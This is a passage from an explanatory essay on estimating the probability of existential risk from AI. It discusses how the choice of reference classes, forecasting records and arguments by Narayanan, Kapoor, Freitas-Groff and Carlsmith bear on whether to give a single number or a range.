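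Combining the classes can even make the dispute worse, because people can move the estimate toward their own view by adding classes. Suppose the supporters of the technology default in the four-way example insisted on listing aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers separately, each at 1%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean would fall from 31.5% to 21.3% without any new evidence. Freitas-Groff's rule of giving less weight to classes that repeat one another is meant to prevent this. But someone still has to judge which classes do, and supporters of different defaults will probably disagree.

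### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say there are only three ways to justify one to a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk. They think past cases don't help because no reference class fits.

Another option is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. We have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

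That leaves personal judgement, which might be acceptable if forecasters could prove their skill, but their records are almost no evidence of how well they estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Telling from their scores which is better, with 95% confidence, would take around a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion with another common scoring method. Pooling many forecasts doesn't solve this, because the forecasters may share a bias.

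Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers mean much to the people who use them. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then interpret just as vaguely. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone an optimist.

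A reader of the essay also objected that nobody says what the probability assumes about human efforts to prevent a disaster. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for the Earth, the risk from asteroids would be zero, but we would still need to deflect them. We can estimate what the risk from asteroids would be if nobody did anything, but it is hard even to describe that case for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful.

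These are strong reasons to distrust any precise probability, including those in this section's invented tables. They count just as much against a confident claim that the risk is negligible, since nobody can check a forecast of one in a million either. Carlsmith holds his estimates "very lightly", but he gives them because readers would find it even harder to see where they disagree with him if he only wrote "significant risk".

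A range is a reasonable compromise because it shows how much the answer depends on choices that nobody can settle. It also distinguishes people who would give the same single number. Someone confident that the risk is about 10% and someone torn equally between 0.1% and 20% would both report roughly 10%, but good evidence for one side of the debate should move the second person much further. But the ends of a range are not firm limits, and some of Freitas-Groff's individual estimates fall well outside his range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

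People also don't need to agree on one figure if every estimate in the range supports the same decision. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk of extinction is above 1%. In the four-way example, the results run from 5.8% to 31.5%, so the measure is worth its cost whether we use the arithmetic or the geometric mean, and whether or not we include the random-goals default. With Freitas-Groff's means of 0.03% and 4%, the decision would depend on which mean we used. A cheaper measure, worth its cost at a risk of only 0.01%, would be justified under either mean. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates, which is easier when the policies cost little.
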